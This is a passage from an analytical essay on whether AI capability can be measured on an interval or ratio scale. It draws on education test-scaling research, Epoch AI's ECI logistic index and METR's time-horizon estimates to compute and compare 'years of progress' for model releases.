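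Bond and Lang tested the finding on two surveys. The first covered about 2,800 children in each grade, and the second followed 11,414 children who entered kindergarten in 1998. In each grade, they measured the gap as the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores. They then searched a flexible family of order-preserving transformations of the scores for the ones that made the gap grow the least and the most between kindergarten and third grade.

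| Scale | Gap in first survey, kindergarten to third grade | Gap in second survey, kindergarten to third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.25 to 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Least growth | 0.24 to 0.06 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Most growth | 0.05 to 0.63 | 0.11 to 0.75 |
| Best prediction of a later test | 0.24 to 0.19 | 0.47 to 0.73 |

In the first survey, the gap more than doubled on the original scale and almost closed on another. The scales that produce the extremes in that survey look strange because they are nearly flat for long stretches and then jump. Bond and Lang reply that early reading may come in tiers, such as recognising letters, recognising words and understanding a text. In a later paper, however, they call the bounds from order alone uninformative.

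The last row of the table shows their attempt at a better scale, the one on which an early test best predicts a later one. On that scale, the gap no longer grew in the first survey but still grew in the second, though only after first grade. *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7* instead used an outcome from outside the tests, replacing each score with the average amount of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. After a correction for measurement error, the gap was large and roughly constant throughout.

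Tying scores to an outside measure still requires a choice of scale. Bond and Lang point out that tying scores to adult wages gives a different scale from tying them to the logarithm of wages, and they regard the choice between the two as a judgement about welfare. Anyone who tied AI capability to economic value would have to make the same choice.

Other education researchers asked which comparisons they could make without a scale. American states used to report progress as the change in the share of pupils who passed a proficiency mark, and this change can depend heavily on where the mark lies. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) simulated two sets of scores in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*. Between the first set and the second, the share of pupils above 500 points rose from 63 to 84%, the share above 700 stayed at 26%, and the share above 800 fell from 5 to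 2%.

Their alternative is the probability that a randomly chosen pupil from the later year outscores a randomly chosen pupil from the earlier year. It is 61% in the simulation, and 50% would mean no overall trend. The calculation uses only the order of scores, so no monotone transformation can change the result. Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, used this probability to compare trends on states' own tests, whose results had consequences for schools, with trends on a national test without such consequences. The state test showed the more positive trend in 62 of the 82 cases he could compare between 2003 and 2005. In 25 cases, one test showed a rise and the other a fall. Ho (2009), in *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests*, extended the approach to gaps between groups and to changes in those gaps.

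Ho still used a scale to average his 82 cases. He converted each probability into the distance between two bell curves that would produce it, and found an average gain of 0.115 standard deviations on state tests and 0.031 on the national test. Any increasing function of the probability would also have been unaffected by rescaling the test scores, so averaging this particular one treats it as an interval scale.

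Bond and Lang also show that an order-only comparison can miss a change in a gap. Suppose a test has four levels, a to d. Two black children score a and c, and two white children score b and c. A year later every child has moved up one level, so the order-only comparison of the groups is the same in both years. But if levels b and c are almost equal, the gap has almost closed. If instead a is almost equal to b, and c to d, a gap has opened where there was almost none.

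More basically, the method can't distinguish small steps from large ones in a series of frontier models. Pupils' scores in neighbouring years overlap a great deal, which is why 61% is informative. But each model in a frontier series beats all the earlier ones, so the probability that a later model scores higher than an earlier one is always 100%.

### Counting months

An ordinalist can still measure AI progress in time, for example by the lag between the dates when a leader and a follower first reached the same level. Anthropic reached GPT-4's level on ECI almost a year after OpenAI, when it released Claude 3 Opus. The same method can compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, or one country's models with another's.

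Lags are on a ratio scale, but equal lags needn't mean equal gaps in capability. A developer three months behind in a year of rapid progress may be further behind in ability than one six months behind in a slow year, but an ordinalist can't tell whether it is.

Lags are also uncertain when the order of the models is uncertain. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.8 ECI points, far less than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score. If GPT-4's true score was at the top of Epoch AI's range, its lead lasted more than 14 months, past the release of Gemini 1.5 Pro. If it was near the bottom, other models may have caught up much sooner.

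The number of times the lead changes hands and the median time at the top measure how contested the frontier is. Both depend on whether the researcher counts models or developers. Suppose developer A leads at first, B overtakes it in month 12, A regains the lead in month 18, B in month 30 and A again in month 42. The lead changes hands four times, and the four completed spells at the top last 12, 6, 12 and 12 months, with a median of 12. Now suppose B also released small updates in months 33, 36 and 39, each of which set a record. The median time at the top drops to 3 months if the researcher counts models, but stays at 12 if the researcher counts developers, because the lead still passes between A and B on the same four dates.

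Rank as a y-axis is even more sensitive to release schedules. Lewis imagines that every other developer gives up while Anthropic holds back a far stronger model. If Anthropic released it in one step on 1 January 2027, the list of records would grow by one, which would look like a slowdown. If it released a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model, the list would grow by a hundred, which would look like an unprecedented burst of progress.

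Rank can look like a good substitute for a scale. Lewis finds that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks on ECI, so charts of the two look much alike. A high correlation between two scales is therefore poor evidence that they agree about the size of any particular step.

### Comparing gaps without measuring them

A strict ordinalist has to deny some things that seem obvious. Claude 3 Opus, which barely beat GPT-4 on ECI, was very plausibly closer in ability to GPT-4 than to GPT-5, even if the ratio of the two distances means nothing. But this compares distances, and some monotone transformation of the scale would reverse the comparison.

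Lewis accepts that people can roughly order gaps even where they can't measure them. For example, people know that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, that the United States is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger. He also grants that capability is closer to linear in ECI than in ECI raised to the 250th power, but he doesn't think this makes ECI close to a true interval scale. People can't order gaps when the gaps are similar in size or the cases differ in kind. Few people could say with confidence whether China is further from Turkey in democracy than Turkey is from Norway.

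This concession is useful because ordering gaps by size limits how many years of progress an advance can represent. If the new gap is smaller than an older one, the advance represents fewer years of progress than the older gap took to cross, and if the new gap is larger, the advance represents more.

The step from GPT-4 to o1 took 1.76 years. If the step from o1 to GPT-5 was smaller, it contained less than 1.76 years of progress. It took 0.64 years, so the discontinuity is at most about 1.1 years. This conclusion requires only a judgment about which step was bigger, not an index. Likewise, calling an advance a ten-year discontinuity one year after the last record means believing that it was bigger than all the progress of the previous eleven years combined.

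People also disagree about which gaps are larger. The step from o1 to GPT-5 is the smaller one on ECI and in doublings of the time horizon, but the larger one in minutes. Intuition doesn't always settle such cases. Lewis recalls that an early version of Epoch AI's index made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Epoch AI suggested that the later step felt smaller because many models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the older scores were unreliable because the data was sparse. Lewis thinks the sizes of both steps came mostly from the statistical model's assumptions.

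### Forecasting from order and dates

Ordinalism is least helpful to forecasters. If lags have been stable, an ordinalist can predict when a follower will reach a level the leader has already reached. If the lead has changed every few months, they can reasonably guess that it will change again soon. But the order and dates of models don't show when a model will reach a level that none has reached before.

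The best score on the invented benchmark had risen from 50 to 80% in three years. A straight line on the raw scale predicts 90% after one more year, while a straight line on the logit scale predicts it after about 1.8 years. An ordinalist has no reason to prefer either date. Someone who favours a scale can reply that later scores will show which forecast was closer, and that a scale that keeps giving good forecasts is useful even if its units aren't really equal. This reply works only for forecasts made in advance, because a rescaling can turn any past record into a straight line.

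Lewis suggests replacing the question "how capable is AI?" with narrower questions, each answered with its own evidence. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, for instance, he would look at incidents, insurance premiums, test results and the testimony of people in the field. For AI as a whole, he thinks economic indicators are the least bad summary. What customers will pay for an upgraded model shows how much the upgrade is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Lewis admits that economic effects are a poor early warning because they arrive late. Extrapolating them is also unreliable. One reader replied that Anthropic's revenue, if its trend continued, would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

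Lewis doesn't rule out a proper scale of capability in future. Early thermometers also disagreed, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, and scientists reached a better temperature scale by repeatedly correcting their instruments and theories against each other. He thinks AI researchers have a harder job, because the thermometers differed by small distortions, whereas ECI and time horizons give trends of different shapes. Scientists could also check a thermometer against the freezing and boiling points of water, but AI has very few such fixed points.

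## The view that a fitted logit scale has equal units

Epoch AI thinks that its index, the ECI, already has the equal steps that Lewis finds missing, so a ten-point gain is the same advance anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the slope of a line on an ECI chart means nothing by itself, but a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI therefore treats the steeper ECI trend since 2024 as an acceleration. It concedes that other things people care about, such as time horizons, need not be linear in ECI points.

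If Epoch AI is right, years of progress on ECI have a definite meaning. Epoch's argument depends on the S-shaped curve it uses to convert benchmark scores into capability estimates.

### From benchmark scores to an index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind ECI. (This Ho works at Epoch AI and is not the Ho who compared school tests.) They give each AI model a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

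score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in the shape of an S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score climbs around that point. Taking the logit of both sides undoes the curve:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

So on every benchmark, the logit of the expected score rises in a straight line with capability.

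Researchers observe only the scores, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores lie closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a complete table. When two models have no test in common, they are compared through other models that link their tests.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slopes with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which sets machine-learning problems on unusual data, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

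The scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Dividing every capability and difficulty by some number and multiplying every slope by it also keeps the predicted scores the same. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current version of ECI first makes the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1, then converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 get their fixed values. Those two models therefore have no error range, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

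These choices amount to a linear rescaling, so they change percentage gains but not years of progress. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gain of 66%. On the published scale, Epoch AI has listed GPT-4 at 126.19, so the gain to GPT-5's 150 is 19%. If GPT-4 were the zero point, the percentage gain would be infinite. The two sets of scores are quite consistent, since converting the paper's scores with the published anchors puts GPT-4 at 125.0.

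Ratios of gaps do carry over. o1 stands 65% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the paper and 68% on the published scale, a small difference that arises because the two fits used different data. Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a yardstick, which puts o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, about half a gap above GPT-4. They worry, though, that people's intuitions about the size of that gap may not be reliable.

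### The case for the logit

Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve because they wanted scores to rise roughly in proportion to capability and to flatten smoothly near 0 and 100%. Test theory offers a more ambitious argument for it.

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of tests in which every question has the same slope. If that slope is 1, the logit of a pupil's chance of success is ability minus difficulty, and one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every question. The gain in percentage points depends on the question, so a pupil who gains one unit might go from 10 to 23% on a hard question, from 50 to 73% on a medium one and from 90 to 96% on an easy one.

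Chess ratings work the same way. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, and the Rasch model is the same model with questions as the opponents. The Elo scale takes the logarithm of strength, with 400 points for each factor of ten. A player who gains 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8 against every opponent. Their chance of winning rises from 50% to 64% against a former equal, and from 9% to 15% against someone who was 400 points stronger.

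This supplies the sort of evidence about differences that Suppes and Zinnes required for an interval scale. Saying that pupil A is as far above B as B is above C means that both gaps multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Test results could contradict this. If A's odds were twice B's on one question and five times B's on another, no Rasch scale would fit. By contrast, a scale built to straighten one record of progress is guaranteed to fit that record, so the record can't test the scale.

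*Some Latent Trait Models*, a textbook chapter from the 1960s, separates the conventional part of such a scale from the empirical part. It starts with a single question, which four groups of pupils might answer correctly 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the time. A tester can give the groups abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and both choices fit the results, because the choice only defines the scale. Once the tester has chosen, the groups' observed success rates on a second question determine its curve.

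If every question turns out to have the same curve, shifted left or right, the tester has learned something about the questions. That pattern also determines the scale. Any rescaling that kept the curves as shifted copies of one another would have to turn equal shifts into equal shifts, and with enough questions of different difficulty, only a linear rescaling does that.

### What the fit leaves undecided

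Even a perfect Rasch scale can take another form. The same chapter replaces each ability and difficulty with its exponential, after which the chance of success is

ability ÷ (ability + difficulty)

The predicted chances are identical, but now doubling a pupil's ability doubles the odds on every question, and the curves are stretched copies of one another instead of shifted ones. If a pupil gains one unit and then another on the old scale, the second gain is 2.7 times as large as the first on the new scale. In the invented benchmark, that choice between logits and odds separated 3.4 years of progress from 15. The Rasch model makes it natural to call two gains equal if they multiply the odds by the same factor, but no test result requires us to treat equal ratios as equal amounts.

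ECI also lacks the property that made the Rasch scale attractive, because its benchmarks have different slopes. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Questions on ordinary exams also differ in slope. *Some Latent Trait Models* reports that in five language tests with 3,805 examinees, some questions separated strong candidates from weak ones much better than others did. The variation was at least five times what sampling error would produce.

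However, if the logit of every benchmark score is a straight-line function of capability, the ratio of two gaps between models is the same on every benchmark, even though the sizes of the gaps differ. Models with capabilities of 140, 145 and 150 should score 39, 49 and 59% on WeirdML, and 25, 48 and 72% on ARC-AGI. The logit steps are about 2.5 times as large on ARC-AGI, but the two steps on each benchmark are equal. Converting a gap into years of progress requires only the ratio of gaps, so unequal slopes don't refute Epoch AI's claim, provided that the logistic curve is right for every benchmark.

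There is reason to doubt that this view is exactly right. ECI applies the logistic curve to a benchmark's average score, whereas Rasch applied it to single questions, and the average of many logistic curves is not generally logistic. Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks don't publish results question by question. Suppose every question on a benchmark obeys the Rasch model, with half at a difficulty of −3 and half at +3. A model whose ability improves from 0 to 1 raises its average score from 50 to 55%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. Improving from 2 to 3 raises the score from 63 to 75%, which multiplies the odds by 1.7. If the difficulties are instead spread evenly over a wide range, the average score climbs in nearly a straight line between its floor and its ceiling.

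Guessing also distorts the scale. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Suppose two models score 30% and 40%, which puts them 0.44 logits apart. If a researcher first rescales the scores so that 25% counts as zero, they become 6.7% and 20%, which are 1.25 logits apart, nearly three times as far. Errors in a benchmark's answer key have a similar effect at the top of the scale, since they can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

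Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, showed how real data can make a different scale look attractive. In all six of his sets of test results, harder questions tended to have steeper curves. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and removed it by transforming the ability scale. The new scale fitted the answers just as well once the curves changed to match, by the principle that Bond and Lang took from him.

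Such a transformation can change the relative distances between questions. Suppose three questions have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, and slopes of 1, 2 and 4. If we replace each ability x with 2ˣ, the questions move to 1, 2 and 4, and their curves become equally steep at the halfway mark. But the last two questions are now twice as far apart as the first two, although the two distances were equal before. So the distances depend on whether the tester wants logistic curves or equal slopes.

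The choice arises for ECI too. Lewis estimates that ECI's benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. Newer benchmarks are mostly harder, so this resembles Lord's pattern. But a scale that evened out the slopes would no longer give every benchmark a logistic curve.

### Which curve fits

The usual alternative to the logistic curve is the normal curve, the running total of the bell curve. *Some Latent Trait Models* cites a proof that, after a change of unit, the two never differ by more than one percentage point. Telling them apart would take very precise scores, but Ho and colleagues' fit typically misses a benchmark score by about ten points.

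In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also replaced the logistic S-curve with a much cruder clipped line, which rises straight from 0 to 100% and is flat on either side. They compared the two using ten-fold cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting each model to nine-tenths of the scores and predicting the rest. The logistic explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped line 86.8%. The logistic did slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity. They concluded that both perform similarly well.

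Yet the two curves imply different units. On the clipped line, equal percentage-point gains on a benchmark are equal gains in capability, so choosing between the curves means choosing between raw scores and logits. That choice more than doubled the last jump in the invented benchmark. The difference is much smaller in the middle of the range. If three models score 20, 50 and 70%, the second step is 0.67 times the first on the clipped line and 0.61 times on the logistic. The choice of curve would therefore barely affect an index that used only middling scores.

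As a precaution, Epoch AI includes a model in the current index only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10 and 90%. But all of a qualifying model's scores count, including those near the floor and ceiling. Epoch AI also treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9% and any score below 0.1% as 0.1%, partly because the statistical distribution it uses for scores can't produce exactly 0 or 100%, whose logits are infinite.

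The appendix shows that both curves predict scores about equally well, but it doesn't compare the resulting distances between GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5. For a claim about equal units, that comparison would matter more than the quality of the fit.

### Joining school tests across grades

Schools have long faced the problem that ECI is meant to solve. A test that suits seven-year-olds is a poor measure of twelve-year-olds' ability, so children take different tests as they grow up. To follow growth over several years, testers join the tests into one scale, usually through questions that neighbouring grades share. They call this vertical scaling, and it has a poor reputation. Depending on the method, children's yearly growth appears to shrink or increase as they move up the grades, and there is little evidence about which is right.

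Suppose third-graders get 50% and fourth-graders 65% on the questions their two tests share, while fourth-graders get 80% and fifth-graders 90% on another shared set. Growth fell by a third in percentage points, from 15 to 10, but rose by almost a third in logits, from 0.62 to 0.81. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the children were closer to the ceiling in the second comparison, and the two methods allow for the ceiling differently.

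ECI joins benchmarks in the same way, so Epoch AI's example of equal advances, from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, depends on similar assumptions. On ARC-AGI, the fitted curve predicts scores below 0.1% for the models at both 100 and 110, so the benchmark barely measures the gap between them. WeirdML's curve is gradual enough to show both advances, with a predicted rise from 2.6 to 5.6% for the earlier one and from 39 to 59% for the later one. Both rises multiply the odds by 2.2. But calling them equal assumes that the logistic curve is right near the floor, where a few lucky guesses can change a score by as much as the whole advance. Without WeirdML, the comparison has to go through a chain of other benchmarks, and it depends on the fitted curve for each of them being right.

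ECI also rests on less data than most school scales. Lewis compares its roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with many scores missing, to ability tests with hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers for each. The scale is least certain at the top. Ho and colleagues found that few models did well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data on those benchmarks came from the flat bottom of the curve. They suspected that the fit made those benchmarks look harder than they were.

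### Does every benchmark need the same curve?

Supporters of ECI can reply that its broad results are stable. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks. Across these fits, the best models improved by a median of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were used, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that sets the zero and the unit also made little difference. These checks are good evidence that the results don't depend much on the choice of benchmarks. They don't test the choice of curve, because every fit used the logistic curve.

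Another reply is based on simplicity. The fit uses no release dates, yet the best models' scores rise roughly in a straight line over time, and one kind of curve describes dozens of unrelated tests. Physicists often prefer a scale on which several laws become simple, and someone could prefer ECI for the same reason. The straight trend is weak support, because it would favour ECI only if progress really had been steady, which is part of what people use the index to find out. The common curve is stronger support, because the scores might not have fitted it.

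A reader of Lewis's essay questioned how much the curve matters. Lewis had called the choice of link function a relatively minor issue, but also argued that ECI must rely on the link function to tell changes in the models from changes in the benchmarks. The reader suggested that the two claims concerned separate assumptions. ECI assumes that all benchmarks share a curve and that this curve is the logistic.

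Lewis accepted the distinction. He thinks that if all benchmarks share a curve, replacing the logistic with something like the clipped line would change exact values and some rankings, but leave the order and the nearly straight trend mostly intact. He compares this to measuring a long distance with several rulers whose tick marks are badly placed. Short readings will be wrong, but the total will be about right as long as the rulers are the same length.

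Lewis sees the shared curve as the more serious assumption. Dropping it leads back to Mokken scaling, where the scores determine only the order of the models. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. When he looked at plots of scores against ECI, some benchmarks were more S-shaped than others, and the data were too noisy to single out the logistic curve.

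Ho and colleagues' own results support some of this doubt. Their index overestimated how well Gemini 2.0 Flash would do on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These results suggest that a single capability number misses some differences between models, a problem that changing the curve would not fix. Still, the index explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

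The reader proposed that Epoch AI refit ECI with several common link functions to see whether the recent speed-up survives. Epoch could also score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, or let a benchmark's slope depend on whether it came out before or after the model. Lewis expected the speed-up to survive a change of link function. He wouldn't count that as proof that the scale was sound, but if the speed-up disappeared, he would take that as strong evidence against the scale. He also proposed simulations to find out whether slight differences between the benchmarks' curves could create large changes in the trend, or whether only distortions too big to miss could do so.

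A rough calculation suggests that a single benchmark would hardly reveal whether a scale's units are equal, though the same distortion across dozens of benchmarks might. Suppose that benchmarks do share a symmetrical S-curve, but on a scale whose units stretch twofold over every 40 ECI points. Each benchmark's curve would then be slightly lopsided when measured in ECI points. The climb from 20 to 50% would take about 35% more points than the climb from 50 to 80% on a benchmark as gradual as WeirdML, but only 12% more on one as steep as ARC-AGI. Predicted scores on a WeirdML-like benchmark would differ from a logistic curve's by less than five percentage points, about half the typical error in Ho and colleagues' fit.

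That small distortion would make the advance from 140 to 150 twice as large as the advance from 100 to 110. But it would make the step from 145 to 150 only 9% larger than the step from 140 to 145, and GPT-5's advance over o1 would rise from 0.8 to 1.0 years of progress. ECI is therefore a better guide to the relative size of neighbouring advances than of advances 40 points apart, provided capability is closer to the logit of benchmark success than to the odds.

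## The view that capability should be read in hours, compute or bits

An ECI point has no meaning outside ECI. Some researchers prefer to describe AI models in units that people already use for other things, such as hours of human work, arithmetic operations in a training run, or bits of information. These units have a natural zero, so they form ratio scales in Stevens's sense. Fithian calls this tie to an outside scale the key idea behind METR's time horizons, and cites the Lexile framework for reading ability as a precedent.

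### Why hours go on a log axis

Two scales can both have a true zero and still differ on which of two gains is larger. Miles per gallon and gallons per 100 miles are both valid measures of fuel economy, and both have a true zero. Suppose a car model improves from 10 miles per gallon to 20, and years later from 20 to 40. In miles per gallon, the later improvement is twice as large as the first. In gallons per 100 miles, consumption falls from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5, so the later improvement is half as large.

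On a log axis the disagreement goes away, because doubling miles per gallon is the same improvement as halving gallons per mile. Since ln(xᵖ) = p × ln x, raising a quantity to a power only multiplies its logarithm by a constant, and that constant cancels when progress is measured in years. Converting miles per gallon to gallons per mile is the case where p = −1. So two people who disagree over whether capability goes with working time or with its square will still get the same years of progress, as long as both count equal ratios as equal steps. This seems a better argument for the log axis than the usual one, which is that the trend looks straight on it. But it gives no reason to use a log axis to someone who thinks that equal differences in hours are what matter.

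### How METR turns success rates into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times that people took when they succeeded at it. For 29% of the tasks in the 2026 version METR had no usable times, Fithian reports, and relied on an expert's figure instead. The curve for each AI model has the equation

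ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = A − s × log₂ t

In the equation logit(p) = A − s log₂(t), p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes, A is the model's ability, and s is the amount by which each doubling of task length lowers the logit of success. At p = 50% the logit is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(A/s) minutes. With s = 1, a model with A = 6 has a horizon of 64 minutes, and one with A = 7 has a horizon of 128 minutes.

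This equation is nearly the same as ECI's, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a benchmark's fitted difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take people. If s is the same for every model, equal increases in the logit of success multiply the horizon by the same factor, so METR's log axis is also a logit scale.

The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume the exponential trend. The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and got the same doubling time for the whole period. For models released since 2023, however, the doubling time was 131 days, and it was shorter still from 2024. The scale is least certain at the top, because METR had timed people on only five of the enlarged suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

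### The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. After METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, it had their horizons at 293 and 719 minutes. GPT-4, released 2.7 years before Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. The years of progress in the step are therefore

raw minutes: 2.7 × (719 − 293) ÷ (293 − 4) = 4.0 years

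log minutes: 2.7 × ln(719 ÷ 293) ÷ ln(293 ÷ 4) = 0.56 years

The two releases were only 0.2 years apart, so the discontinuity size is 3.8 years on one axis and about 0.4 on the other. In raw minutes, the gain of 426 also exceeds Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so one version update would count for more than all earlier progress in AI. Few people who used both models would say the update was that large.

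The figures are also sensitive to measurement error, and much more so in raw minutes. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that removing the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but barely changes other models' horizons.

| Horizon for Opus 4.6 | Years of progress, raw minutes | Years of progress, log minutes |
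|---|---|---|
| 719 minutes (METR's estimate) | 4.0 | 0.56 |
| 431 minutes (without public tasks) | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| 5 hours (bottom of the interval) | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 34 | 1.6 |

Without the public tasks, the step on the log axis is almost exactly on trend. Errors that affect both models matter much less. METR found that its logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks, and that reasonable alternatives to the curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. If the horizons of both Opus models were 35% lower, the step would still equal 4.0 years in raw minutes and about 0.6 years in log minutes.

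The size of the jump also depends on the success rate chosen. At 80% instead of 50%, the time horizon grew by only about 40% from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, or roughly 1.1 years of progress in raw minutes.

METR's January table predates both the correction and Opus 4.6, but it can be used to make the same calculation for the preceding step. It lists GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 and Opus 4.5 at 320. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 took 0.3 years and amounts to 1.2 years of progress in raw minutes, or 0.24 in log minutes. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 therefore both look like jumps in raw minutes, while in log minutes Opus 4.5 looks slightly behind schedule and Opus 4.6 somewhat ahead.

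In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). January's change of suite had already raised METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the one for a version of GPT-4 by 57%, so older estimates can't be compared directly with new ones.

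### Whether the exponential describes AI or people

Psychologists who time people on tests find that completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. In a common model, the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. A fluent speaker of Portuguese can translate a letter in ten minutes, but someone who has to learn the language first may need a year. We wouldn't usually conclude that the fluent speaker is tens of thousands of times better at languages.

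Suppose that each new AI model can do tasks one notch harder than the last, and that each notch triples the time people need. The models' time horizons would be 1, 3, 9 and 27 minutes. AI would have improved in equal steps of difficulty, and the exponential growth would come from how human completion time rises with difficulty. This is a serious objection to raw minutes, but it has little force against log minutes, because taking the logarithm turns the tripling back into equal steps.

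The size of a jump can also depend on whom we time. METR says its task durations are for people with little context, such as new hires, and its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks from METR's own code. If people with context were ten times as fast on every task, timing them would shrink every horizon tenfold, but years of progress would stay the same in both raw and log minutes. If their advantage grew with task length, so that a t-minute task took them t^0.9 minutes, the step to Opus 4.6 would fall from 4.0 to 3.4 years in raw minutes and stay at 0.56 in log minutes.

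The log axis requires difficulty to rise evenly with the logarithm of human time, but Fithian found that difficulty for AI is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's 4 minutes falls in that range. If the climb from 4 to 30 minutes represented no progress, the trend since GPT-4 would run only from 30 to 293 minutes, and the step to Opus 4.6 would equal 1.1 years of progress, about twice the original 0.56. That is an upper limit, because difficulty isn't perfectly flat over that range.

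### What an hour of work is worth

Someone who favours raw hours can reply that employers pay for time. If a model that completes 12-hour tasks saves three times as much labour as one that completes 4-hour tasks, then it is three times as useful, even if psychologists would not rate the tasks as three times as difficult. On this view, the exponential growth in task length is real because it reflects growth in economic value.

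The reply confuses the length of a task with the amount of work. In its explanation of the horizon, METR says that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. But an employer would still pay a thousand hours' wages for them. A model with a one-hour horizon can already attempt an enormous amount of paid work, and a longer horizon adds the ability to do work that can't be split up. How much that ability is worth depends on the job and on how much it costs to find the failures.

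OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives success rates for coding agents on the company's own research tasks, complicates the reply further. From March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Length was only part of what made a task hard. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

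METR's equation converts these rates into a rough horizon for real work. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below METR's corrected estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, although they come from different models and tasks. The growth rate, about one doubling every five months, is less surprising. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success fell off more slowly with task length in October. The 80% estimates extrapolate well below the shortest tasks in the data, so they deserve little trust on their own.

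Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He blames benchmarks that favour tasks a computer can mark. METR seems to share some of this worry. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update had models design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. An employer pays roughly the same for an hour of designing evaluations as for an hour of fixing code, but the two are evidently not equally hard for AI.

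### A horizon that never ends

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially because they think a model of finite skill could have an infinite horizon. METR's equation shows how this could happen. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, its horizon depends on s, the drop in the logit of its success rate for each doubling of task length.

| Drop per doubling (s) | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 100-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
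|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 25% | 21 hours |
| 0.25 | 90% | 63% | 442 hours |
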